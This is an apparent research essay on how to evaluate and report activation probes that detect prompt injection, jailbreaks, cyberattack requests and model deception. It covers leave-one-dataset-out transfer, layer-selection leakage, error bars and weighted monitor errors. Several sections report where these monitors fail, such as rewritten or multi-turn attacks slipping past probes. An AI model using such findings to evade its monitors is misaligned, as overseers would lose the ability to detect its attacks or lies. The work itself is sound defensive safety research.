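On single-class datasets, a fixed threshold mixes up how well a design detects attacks with how readily it flags anything. Linear flags 100% of InjecAgent, but it also flags 92.7% of the harmless requests in xLAM. MultiMax flags 6.6% of InjecAgent and 0.1% of xLAM. Linear therefore gains on the malicious-only average and loses on the harmless-only one, and MultiMax does the opposite, though neither separates the two datasets well. Attention separates them best, flagging 56.1% and 0.5%. MLP gets them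 the wrong way round, with 35.8% and 99.8%. (As always with LODO, each design's two figures come from different probes.)

Linear's first place on the malicious-only datasets is also a poor guide to its usual performance. It ranks first on only two of the nine datasets, InjecAgent and LLMail (a collection of email attacks), and last on HarmBench, Mosscap and WildJailbreak. Its median accuracy, 85.7%, is the lowest of the five designs, while Attention and MultiMax share the highest, 90.6%. Without InjecAgent and LLMail, MultiMax would have the highest mean accuracy, 87.6%, compared with 79.0% for Linear.

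MultiMax's lead on the harmless-only datasets is also fragile. MultiMax correctly passes 86.8% of the Enron emails, while Attention passes 65.1%. Without Enron, Attention would lead by 89.9% to 89.1%.

### A dataset that every design fails

The APIGen-MT dataset, described in *APIGen-MT*, contains synthetic conversations between a simulated user and an agent that uses tools. All of its prompts are harmless, but every design flags at least 97% of them. Each design's lowest accuracy on any dataset is therefore between 0.0% and 2.9%. This score mostly reflects how hard APIGen-MT is and gives almost no basis for choosing between the five designs.

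David and colleagues attribute the failure to an extreme shift in the scale of the scores. That is plausible, but APIGen-MT has no malicious prompts, so its accuracies cannot show whether the probes would still rank attacks above these conversations. Another possible cause is the training data. Like APIGen-MT, AgentDojo and InjecAgent contain agents using tools, but almost all of their prompts are malicious, so a probe could learn to treat such conversations as a sign of an attack. The training data also included harmless requests from xLAM, but they did not prevent the failure.

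Without APIGen-MT, the minimum does separate the designs. Attention is first with 22.7%, just ahead of Mean Linear with 22.2%, but the two minimums reflect different kinds of error. Attention does worst on LLMail, where it misses 77% of the attacks, while Mean Linear does worst on xLAM, where it flags 78% of harmless requests. A company worried about missed attacks would not treat these as equivalent. If xLAM were left out as well, Mean Linear would lead with a minimum of 38.4%, against 22.7% for Attention.

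APIGen-MT makes the minimum uninformative, but that alone would hardly justify dropping it from the benchmark. Both AUROC summaries already leave it out, along with the other 21 single-class datasets. A reader who saw only Attention's mean AUROC of 0.918 would not know that the design flags nearly every conversation in one harmless dataset.

### Findings that do and do not depend on the summary

Every design does much worse on unfamiliar datasets, whichever average is used. Under cross-validation, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.998 and accuracy above 99%. Under LODO, no design has a mean AUROC above 0.918 or a weighted accuracy above 82.1%. All five designs also fail on APIGen-MT.

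Attention and MLP are the only pair of designs with a consistent order in the table. Attention does at least as well in every row, and the two are almost exactly tied on the mixed datasets. But MLP overtakes Attention on weighted accuracy when xLAM is removed, so the order does not hold in general.

Which design is best depends on the summary. Attention has the strongest overall case because it is never lower than third in the table, but the rows reuse the same datasets, so they are not independent evidence. David and colleagues write that the choice of left-out dataset affects LODO performance more than the choice of design does. This is true of the averages, where the designs differ by less than five points on weighted accuracy. On individual datasets, however, the best and worst designs are more than 20 points apart in 11 of 29 cases, and on xLAM they are 99.7 points apart. These differences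 largely cancel in the average because different designs do best on different datasets.

Linear has the lowest weighted accuracy and mean AUROC, but *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a post from Zenity Labs, where David, Fomin and LeVi work, describes it as the baseline design that the company deploys. David, Fomin and LeVi also tested a way to improve Linear without changing its design. They added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retrained the probe on the activation at the end of that text. Weighted accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, which would put Linear second, behind MultiMax. Mean TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 38.9% to 47.2%, higher than for any of the five original designs. The comparison favours Linear because the other four designs were not retrained with the added text.

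## Choices made after seeing the test data, and error bars

A published transfer score usually belongs to one probe out of many that the researcher could have reported. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, trained a probe on each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all. If a researcher uses labels from a target dataset to choose among probes, the target is no longer fully unseen, even if none of its examples were in the training data.

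She can leak target labels this way when choosing the layer, token position, probe type, threshold, sign or list of datasets. A choice that suits the targets she has looked at may also fail on the next one. One of the deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compares a model's activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?". They gave it the opposite of the intuitive sign, based on their results.

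Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) later tested this probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using Llama-3.3-70B playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They ran two tests, and neither sign worked on both. When the ordinary assistant gave the true answers and the characters gave the false ones, the AUROC was 0.196, so the intuitive sign would have given 0.804. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, the AUROC was 0.655, so the intuitive sign would have given 0.345.

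### Seven configurations and 17 datasets

Fomin used layer 31 at the last token of the user's message for his main results on Llama-3.1-8B. He also ran the LODO test with six other configurations (combinations of layer and token position). Accuracy on Dolly hardly changed, but accuracy on LLMail ranged from 24.1% to 84.0%. The averages below, calculated from his results, weight each dataset equally.

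| Rule for choosing the configuration | Labels the choice uses | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, last user token, for every dataset | None | 80.6% |
| The single configuration with the best mean | All 17 datasets | 81.4% |
| The best configuration for each dataset | That dataset | 85.8% |
| For each dataset, the configuration with the best mean on the other 16 | The other 16 datasets | About 78% |

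A researcher could not expect 85.8% on new datasets, because finding the best configuration for each one requires its labels. The extra 5.2 points are mostly not due to chance. On LLMail, for example, the best configuration beats the default by 12.6 points, and the standard error of the accuracy is under half a point because the dataset has about 10,000 prompts. That configuration does work better on LLMail, but a researcher could learn this only from LLMail's labels, so a larger test set would not fix the problem.

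The last row is lower than the first because of LLMail. For most target datasets, layer 27 at the last user token has the best mean on the other 16. When LLMail is the target, layer 31 at the final token of the prompt has the best mean, but its accuracy on LLMail is only 29.1%. On the remaining datasets, this selection rule averages about 81%, the same as the default.

The best configuration also depends on how the researcher averages the scores. At layer 31, the final token of the prompt scores higher than the last user token when every dataset counts equally (80.9% vs. 80.6%), but lower when every prompt counts equally (78.9% vs. 81.8%).

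### How much luck adds

Suppose ten layers have the same true AUROC, and a researcher measures each with independent, normally distributed error (standard error 0.02). The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the highest measured AUROC will be about 0.03 too high on average. With 80 layers, the overestimate is about 0.05. The same effect biases the minimum of a large matrix downward.

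In practice, she tests every layer on the same examples, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. A lucky sample of easy examples therefore raises all the scores together, which doesn't help any one layer to win. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ, then

expected inflation = 1.54 × 0.02 × √(1 − ρ)

This is 0.022 when the correlation is 0.5 and 0.010 when it is 0.9. The shared error remains in the reported score as ordinary uncertainty.

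In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the inflation. They trained probes to read properties of words, such as the last letter, from the activations of 16 models, using 12 layers and 800 examples per task. Picking the best layer after seeing the test results gave accuracies 0.001 to 0.019 higher than choosing the layer on other examples. If the 12 layers had been equally good and their errors independent, the inflation could have been nearly 0.03.

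A tiny selection set can make the choice of layer almost arbitrary. Mehta chose layers by their balanced accuracy on labelled responses, but the set for the Qwen model contained only two unsafe actions, both from the same scenario family. Detecting one more unsafe action raises balanced accuracy by 0.25. Mehta warns that the error bars for individual layers do not account for picking the best of many layers.

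### Which scores a selection rule can flatter

To compare four language models, Fomin chose each model's layer by overall LODO accuracy, so all 17 targets influenced the choice. This probably did not inflate the Llama-3.1-8B result, since he describes layer 31 as a default and kept it even though layer 27 had a slightly higher weighted accuracy (82.3% against 81.8%). The LODO scores for Gemma and the two Qwen models may be slightly too high. If so, the true gap between cross-validation and LODO is larger than reported, so his main conclusion still holds.

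In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tuned their probe only on transfer between types of truth. They first compared every fifth layer and kept the best five. At those layers they compared three types of probe and three ways of using the tokens, and finally they tried six strengths of regularisation. These choices could inflate the scores in the 20 cells that pair one truth type with another, but only to a limited extent, because all 20 had to share one configuration.

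The cells showing good transfer among truth types were therefore tuned, while those showing near-chance transfer to lying were not. Luck could not produce a gap that large, but a different layer might have transferred better to lying.

The difference Ying and colleagues found between base and chat models also depends on the regularisation. For the Qwen models, it appears only with a penalty of 1, not with the tuned value of 0.0001.

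The 2024 comparison of truth probes on 18 datasets chose its best probe on validation examples and reported results on separate test examples, so the results aren't inflated by picking the probe that happened to do best on the test examples. But both sets of examples came from the same datasets, and the chosen probe may have suited those 18 in particular. Its average of 92.8% recovered accuracy is a fair estimate for new examples from these datasets, but is probably too high for a new dataset.

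### Choosing without the target's labels

The simplest remedy is to make every choice using held-out examples from the source data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on its training set, and notes that this choice cannot bias the evaluation sets.

However, source data may be a poor guide to transfer, especially if many layers score almost perfectly on it. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar rule for eight earlier probes, but for two of them it would have picked layers 4 and 5 out of 80. They instead chose the layers for those two on a separate role-play dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36, and they acknowledge that this gave the two probes an advantage. One of the two still had an AUROC of only 0.438 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so an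 unfair choice of layer does not explain its failure.

Nested selection uses transfer to choose the configuration, without using the final target. For LODO it works as follows.

1. Set aside one target dataset.
2. Leave out each remaining dataset in turn, train a probe on the others with every candidate configuration, and test it on the one left out.
3. Choose the configuration with the best average in these inner tests.
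4. Retrain with that configuration on all the remaining datasets, and test once on the target.
5. Repeat for every target and average the results.

The "about 78%" in the table above comes from a shortcut that skips the inner retraining. Fomin tested probes on the other 16 datasets, but all of those probes had the final target in their training data. A fully nested version would need one probe for each pair of left-out datasets and each configuration, which is 136 × 7 = 952 probes, plus 17 final ones. Fomin trained 119 for the seven configurations. The nested version is feasible with logistic regression, since each probe takes minutes to train.

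With a transfer matrix, the researcher can choose the layer for a given target by averaging the cells that don't involve that target as either source or target. This needs no extra training, because each probe has only one source. Ying and colleagues could have tuned on four truth types and reported transfer to the fifth, holding out each type in turn.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used nested selection within a single dataset of 444 programming tasks and obtained an AUROC of 0.881. Over 50 random splits, the procedure chose layer 30 in 16, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. This instability did no harm because the eight candidate layers' average cross-validated AUROCs differed by only 0.005. In Fomin's transfer tests, by contrast, the choice of layer can determine whether a probe works at all.

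A researcher can also reserve some targets for selection alone, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does with one of its environments. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* uses one separate dataset to cut its 480 probes to six before further tests. This method is simple, but it leaves fewer targets for testing, and the result depends on which ones the researcher reserves.

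Selection can also change which method scores highest. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine ways of training image classifiers on seven collections of datasets. The table shows average accuracy on the left-out datasets for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is meant to train classifiers to ignore cues that work only in some datasets.

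| Settings chosen with | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out source examples | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each source dataset left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Labelled examples from the target | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM beats ordinary training only when settings are chosen using target labels, and only because of Colored MNIST, where choosing this way raises IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%. On the other six collections, ordinary training still leads, by 70.7% to 69.0%. Nested selection gives a fair score but doesn't guarantee good settings. Leaving out each source in turn gave the worst settings here, again mostly because of Colored MNIST.

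Testing every layer on the target is still legitimate if the question is whether the model's activations contain the information at all. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) does this and describes its best-layer AUROC as the strongest signal available, not as the result of a selection procedure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label such results clearly and to limit how often they test on the target. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several targets, because a setting is easier to fit to one target than to several at once.

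### Fixing the list of targets in advance

Dropping a dataset can raise mean accuracy more than changing the layer. Without HarmBench, the mean accuracy of Fomin's default configuration would rise from 80.6% to 82.9%, about three times the gain from switching to the best single configuration.

A researcher can rule this out by registering her plan, with a date, before she computes any target scores. The plan should list the targets and their families, the rules for excluding a dataset, the rule for choosing the configuration, and the summary she will report. If she then finds that a target has bad labels, she can report the result with and without that target. Acharya and colleagues registered the criteria for their conclusions in advance. In one registered test, they examined whether putting a question before a word changes how the model encodes the word. They reported that the question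 made no more difference than an arbitrary change of wording.

Registration protects less well when the targets are well-known public datasets, because a researcher who has read that probes fail on HarmBench can leave it off her list without running anything.

### Uncertainty over examples and over datasets

Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC of 0.912. This interval covers how much the score might change with new prompts from the same 17 datasets, but not with a new dataset. Accuracy varies by more than 50 points across the existing datasets.

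The two kinds of uncertainty are easier to compare on one statistic, the mean accuracy of 80.6%.

- For new prompts from the same datasets, the standard error is about 0.24 points, so the 95% interval is 80.6% ± 0.5.
- For new datasets, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 17 accuracies divided by √17, or 16.4/4.12 = 4.0 points. The 95% interval is 80.6% ± 8.4.

Researchers collect datasets that are public and convenient, but the second calculation treats them as a random sample of the datasets the probe might be used on. Even the wider interval therefore understates the uncertainty about how well the probe would perform on data from a very different source.

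Resampling gives a similar answer without a formula for each statistic. The researcher draws at random from the 17 datasets 17 times, allowing repeats, computes the mean, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the means estimates the uncertainty over datasets. If some datasets are closely related, she should draw whole families. In a transfer matrix, she should draw datasets, not cells, because each dataset affects both a row and a column. If a draw includes the same dataset twice, she must leave out the cells that pair it with itself.

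The same rule applies at other levels. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent, and Acharya and colleagues resample whole families of language models. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

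Repeating a random split many times does not replace a larger sample. Di Cicco reports an interval of ± 0.008 from 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for the AUROC gives about ± 0.035 for 444 tasks, even before accounting for other kinds of programming task.

### Comparing two probes on the same targets

A target that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the others, so much of the variation in scores between datasets is shared. A paired comparison removes this shared part by subtracting one probe's score from the other's on each target. *Time for a change* (2016) describes the usual procedure for comparing classifiers, which is to compute one average difference per dataset and then test whether those differences are consistently above or below zero.

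On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe on raw activations has a mean LODO accuracy 4.1 points higher than the probe on sparse-autoencoder features. Treating the two sets of 17 accuracies as unrelated gives a standard error of 6.9 points for this difference. Pairing them by dataset reduces the standard error to 2.6 points, but the 95% interval still runs from −1.3 to 9.6. The raw-activation probe is less accurate on nine of the 17 datasets, and about half of its average lead comes from BIPIA.

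These differences are so uneven that a test based on ranks is safer than one that assumes a bell curve. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for two classifiers and the Friedman test for more. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the wins with the ranks of the losses. The ranks add up to 95 for the raw probe and 58 for the other. If neither probe were better in general, a gap at least this large between the two totals would occur about 40% of the time.

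Yet the intervals for the pooled AUROCs, 0.911 to 0.915 and 0.836 to 0.841, are far apart. The raw probe is clearly better on this mixture of prompts, but results from 17 datasets do not establish that it would be more accurate on a new dataset. On Gemma-3-27B, the sparse-autoencoder probe does better, with a weighted accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the raw probe.

Pairing results by example also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that comparing two language models question by question can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing their averages can. But a paper that tests each dataset separately and counts the significant wins will find some by chance. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that in 100 comparisons with no real differences, about five will be significant at the usual 5% level, and it proposes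 corrected counts.

### What a handful of targets can support

The interval for an average is very wide when there are few targets. The table assumes that accuracies vary between datasets as much as they do in Fomin's benchmark.

| Number of independent targets | 95% interval for the mean, in points |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 41 |
| 5 | ± 20 |
| 10 | ± 12 |
| 17 | ± 8 |
| 30 | ± 6 |

The most important numbers may be based on even fewer datasets than the headline figure. For example, the raw probe's average of 73.2% on Fomin's malicious-only datasets covers only six datasets, and its interval is about 51% to 95%.

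A small number of targets also limits comparisons between probes. If two probes are equally good in general, one of them will win on all five of five independent targets with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. Winning on all five therefore just misses the usual 5% standard, while winning on all six of six meets it, at about 3%. Related datasets provide less independent evidence, so six targets from two families would not be enough. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) notes more generally that another sample of datasets could rank the same classifiers differently.

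A single target dataset can still disprove a broad claim. If a probe catches 43% of 400 harmful requests, sampling error is too small to explain that result if the true rate were 90%, and good results on other datasets would not make the probe reliable on this one.

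## Matching the summary to the claim and writing it up

"The probe generalises" can mean at least four things, and a score that supports one of them may say little about the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model has a direction shared by several kinds of lie | A probe trained on some dataset families works on a family left out of training, and does better there than a classifier that sees only the text |
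| A probe trained on one particular dataset finds that direction | That dataset's row of the transfer matrix, with the layer and settings chosen without target labels |
| One probe method transfers better than another | Paired differences on the same targets, with the same training data and equal tuning, over enough independent families |
| A probe can serve as a monitor | Misses and false alarms for one fixed probe and threshold, on text like the text it will screen |

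AUROC suits the first three claims, while the fourth also needs a threshold. The first claim, the most disputed of the four, is about the model rather than any one probe, so a researcher may search every layer for the direction as long as she reports the search.

### What failed transfer can show

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used five question-answering datasets, one about biology, and two sets of maths problems. Probes trained on similar general-knowledge questions transferred to each other, but most other pairs transferred badly. Most pairs of weight vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), and pairs with more similar weights transferred better. Azizian and colleagues concluded that models probably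 have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

The toy example from the section on leaving datasets out shows why this doesn't follow. Its activations are (y, 2y) in dataset A and (y, −2y) in dataset B, with y = +1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones. The probe trained on A has weights (1, 2), so it gives texts in B a score of y − 4y = −3y, and its AUROC there is 0. The probe trained on B has weights (1, −2), so the cosine between the two probes' weights is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Yet the first entry alone separates both datasets perfectly, so a shared direction exists even though transfer fails and the probes look dissimilar.

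The choice of layers also limits the conclusion. Azizian and colleagues tested the last layer and a layer three-quarters of the way through the model. Ying and colleagues, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate layers, and Poulis and colleagues found that a reversal in early layers disappeared in the middle ones.

Cosine similarity has a weakness of its own, because it counts every entry of the activations equally, including those that hardly vary. Weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but if the second entry is constant, the two probes rank all texts identically. Ying and colleagues therefore use a Mahalanobis version:

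similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's activations, so the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for plain cosine. We would expect a strong relationship, since a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a successful probe will usually succeed too. The measure helps explain which transfers fail, but it does not show whether the model has a shared direction that neither probe found.

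A small cosine can also be larger than chance would produce. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on three benchmarks and describes them as near-orthogonal. The largest absolute cosine for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.10. Two random directions in that model's 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.10 may reflect a little shared structure.

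### What joint training can show

Ying and colleagues reply that failed transfer between pairs of datasets may only mean that the probes did not find the general direction. They cite a joint probe trained on every dataset, which did about as well on each one as the best individual probe.

This inference can also fail. Suppose the activations are (y, 0) in dataset A and (0, y) in dataset B. Each dataset's probe scores 0.5 on the other because it gives every text the same output. A joint probe with weights (1, 1) is perfect on both, but it only adds two separate detectors together, and it would score 0.5 on a third dataset with its own cue. When the activations have thousands of entries, finding a direction like (1, 1) that works on both datasets is weak evidence of a common notion of truth.

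Adding detectors together can reduce performance. Suppose seven independent cues each separate the classes in their own dataset by four standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.998. If every dataset also varies equally along the other six cues, adding all seven multiplies the noise by √7, which reduces the separation to 1.5 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.86. But if each dataset varies only along its own cue, adding the detectors doesn't reduce performance, so a joint probe that matches the specialised ones could still be a combination of separate detectors.

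Azizian and colleagues' results look rather like this. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and both did slightly worse than the specialised probes. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping probes would interfere with each other. But only opposed probes interfere, and seven identical probes add up to the same probe, so the result is consistent with a common cue as well as with separate ones.

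In other experiments, Ying and colleagues found both shared and dataset-specific signals. They trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across the datasets. After they removed 21 shared directions in stages, probes trained on single datasets still did well on their own data but were mostly near chance on the others. So there are separate cues that a joint probe could combine, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

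They also added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. Most of the dataset-specific directions strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general direction weakened it. This suggests that the model may not use the general direction. However, the test favoured the specific directions, because the questions were all factual and the general direction also reflected sycophancy.

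A better test leaves the target's whole family out of training. If each family has its own cue, a joint probe should stay near chance on the held-out family no matter how many others it trains on. If the families partly share a signal, the probe's score should tend to rise as more families are added to training, because the shared signal accumulates while the separate cues do not.

The results of such tests are mixed. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially on every target. Replacing the linear probe with a network of 16 small expert probes did not help. Even the best combination of the six other probes, chosen using target labels, did worse than the target's own probe. This shows that the target has some signal of its own, but it may still share some with the other datasets.

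Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, while joint training without the target dataset gave 0.73 to 0.91 on instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Those averages exclude HaluEval, the dataset on which their TruthfulQA probes were reversed. Liu and colleagues also saw a gain from training on 41 varied datasets. Together, these results favour partly shared signals alongside dataset-specific ones. They don't support the stronger claim that any one dataset is enough to reveal a universal direction.

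A direction may work well even if the model did not learn it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran a simulation in which a linear probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained, random network about 100 units wide. They recommend also testing on new conditions, but very wide random networks did nearly as well as trained ones on that test too. A claim about what a language model has learned is therefore stronger with an untrained network as a control.

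### An error weighted for one use

For a monitor, the importance of each error depends on where it will run. Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. They combined nine test error rates into one score:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on an ordinary dataset therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses on an attack dataset. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights by saying that attacks are very rare (the paper says "true negatives" are, apparently by mistake) and that an occasional flag on a security question is acceptable. They used the same weights to set each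 probe's threshold on separate validation data.

These weights apply to rates, not to individual prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, there are 9,999 harmless prompts for each attack, so a 10-to-1 weighting treats one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. A company can judge whether that ratio is sensible, which it cannot easily do with a plain mean.

The table compares the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected with a variant that has 20 scoring heads instead of ten and combines the heads' scores differently. The last three rows are recalculated from Kramár and colleagues' error rates, using the stated weights.

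| Test data | Weight | Selected probe | 20-head variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 50 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 50 | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Short hard negatives | 2 | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 2 | 11.5% | 24.6% |
| Short attacks | 5 | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Long attacks | 5 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 5 | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Known jailbreaks | 5 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
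| Attacks rewritten by a model | 5 | 42.5% | 22.7% |
| Plain mean | | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Worst case | | 42.5% | 24.6% |
| Weighted error | | 4.2% | 5.1% |

The variant has the better plain mean and worst case, but it would flag about 65,000 of every million ordinary long prompts, compared with 12,000 for the selected probe. The selected probe therefore has the lower weighted error, although it misses more attacks.

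A weighted error of 4.2% needs a reference point because it isn't the share of any set of examples. A monitor that never flags anything would miss every attack and raise no false alarms, giving it a weighted error of 25/129 = 19.4%.

The choice of weights is also a judgement, and a researcher can adjust them after seeing results. Kramár and colleagues report that they changed the attack weight once, from 1 to 5, because the first version led to extremely high miss rates. They publish both sets of results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, ranks first of 16 with the later weights and eighth of 15 with the earlier ones.

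Publishing the nine separate rates matters even more because the printed totals match an attack weight of 2, not the stated 5. A linear probe that averages over all tokens misses 99% of long attacks. Its error is 6.2% in the printed totals but 12.3% with the stated weights. The error of a linear probe that takes the highest moving average only changes from 8.6% to 8.5%, so using the stated weights reverses the ranking of the two probes.

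To set the weights, the company also has to know what it wants to catch. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends defining the threat before choosing a probe to match it. In its tests, a single general probe for deception raised the mean AUROC by only 0.032.

### A reporting template, filled in

Suppose the researcher with the invented Quiz, Role-play and Sales datasets adds a fourth, Trivia, which uses the same template as Quiz. Her report starts with the full matrix of AUROCs, along with the size, class share and family of each dataset.

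| Trained on | Quiz | Trivia | Role-play | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Trivia | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Role-play | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Sales | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| *Family of target* | Facts | Facts | Role-play | Sales |
| *Examples* | 1,000 | 800 | 300 | 600 |
| *Deceptive* | 50% | 50% | 70% | 40% |

Next come the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results for each target. Every column after the first score leaves out the target's whole family.

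| Target | LODO AUROC | AUROC, family left out | Text-only AUROC | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Trivia | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Sales | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The remaining entries fit in a third table.

| Entry | Invented study |
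|---|---|
| Duplicates | 120 Trivia questions that were also in Quiz, removed before testing |
| Selection | Layer chosen from ten on held-out source examples; datasets and summaries fixed in advance |
| Threshold | Source default, a probability of 0.5 |
| Off-diagonal mean | 0.78 over 12 cells (0.97 over two within a family, 0.75 over ten between families) |
| Worst-case transfer | 0.42, Role-play to Sales |
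| Mean with targets left out | 0.86 by dataset; 0.78 by family, counting each family once |
| 95% interval for new families | 0.78 ± 0.26, from three families |

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when a model decides to act or hold back, has a good one-sentence example of the selection entry. It reports that the layer is chosen entirely within the training folds and that the evaluation data stay unseen until the end.

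The text-only column needs a strong classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains text classifiers on the same folds as the probe, using words, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length, and takes the best as the baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models can tell who wrote a text, holds out whole groups of sources and adds a probe on the input embeddings, the token vectors before the network processes them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also compares the probe with always guessing the more common label, and reports how far the probe beats the strongest baseline.

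A classifier that uses only weighted word counts can perform almost as well as an activation probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), such a classifier had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on Gemma's responses, within 0.03 of the probe. But McKenzie and colleagues found that a word-count classifier did much worse than their probe at recognising high-stakes conversations in new datasets.

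The researcher could now write this headline:

> Our deception probes generalise to unseen datasets, with a mean AUROC of 0.86.

Every word is defensible, but Quiz was in the training data when she tested on Trivia, and the reverse. The average also hides the Sales result. A sound version is longer:

> With the target's whole family left out of training, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on factual questions, 0.84 on role-play and 0.66 on sales emails. A text-only classifier came within 0.05 of the probe on role-play and sales emails. At the default threshold, the probe missed 76% of misleading sales emails.

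This is evidence that a signal carries over from other kinds of deception to factual questions, but it doesn't support using the probe to monitor sales emails. Three families are also too few to estimate how well the probe would do on a fourth.

### Questions for a paper that prints one number

The most useful thing a reviewer can request is the score on each dataset with the number of positives and negatives, because she can recalculate many of the summaries from that. She can then ask:

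1. Is the claim about the model, a particular probe, a method or a monitor?
2. How many scores went into the number, how did the authors weight them, and what was the lowest?
3. Did the authors test any dataset that they then left out of the average?
4. How many independent families do the targets form, and did any target have a relative in the training data?
5. How many near-duplicates did the authors find, and did they remove them before testing?
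6. If the number is an AUROC, did they compute it within each dataset or over pooled scores?
7. If it is an accuracy, what data set the threshold, and what would a probe score if it always gave the same answer?
8. Who or what chose the layer, token position and probe type, and did that choice use target labels?
9. How well does a text-only classifier do on the same splits?
10. Does the error bar cover new examples from the same datasets, or new datasets?
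11. If the score uses weights for different errors, when did the authors fix them, and does the ranking survive other reasonable weights?
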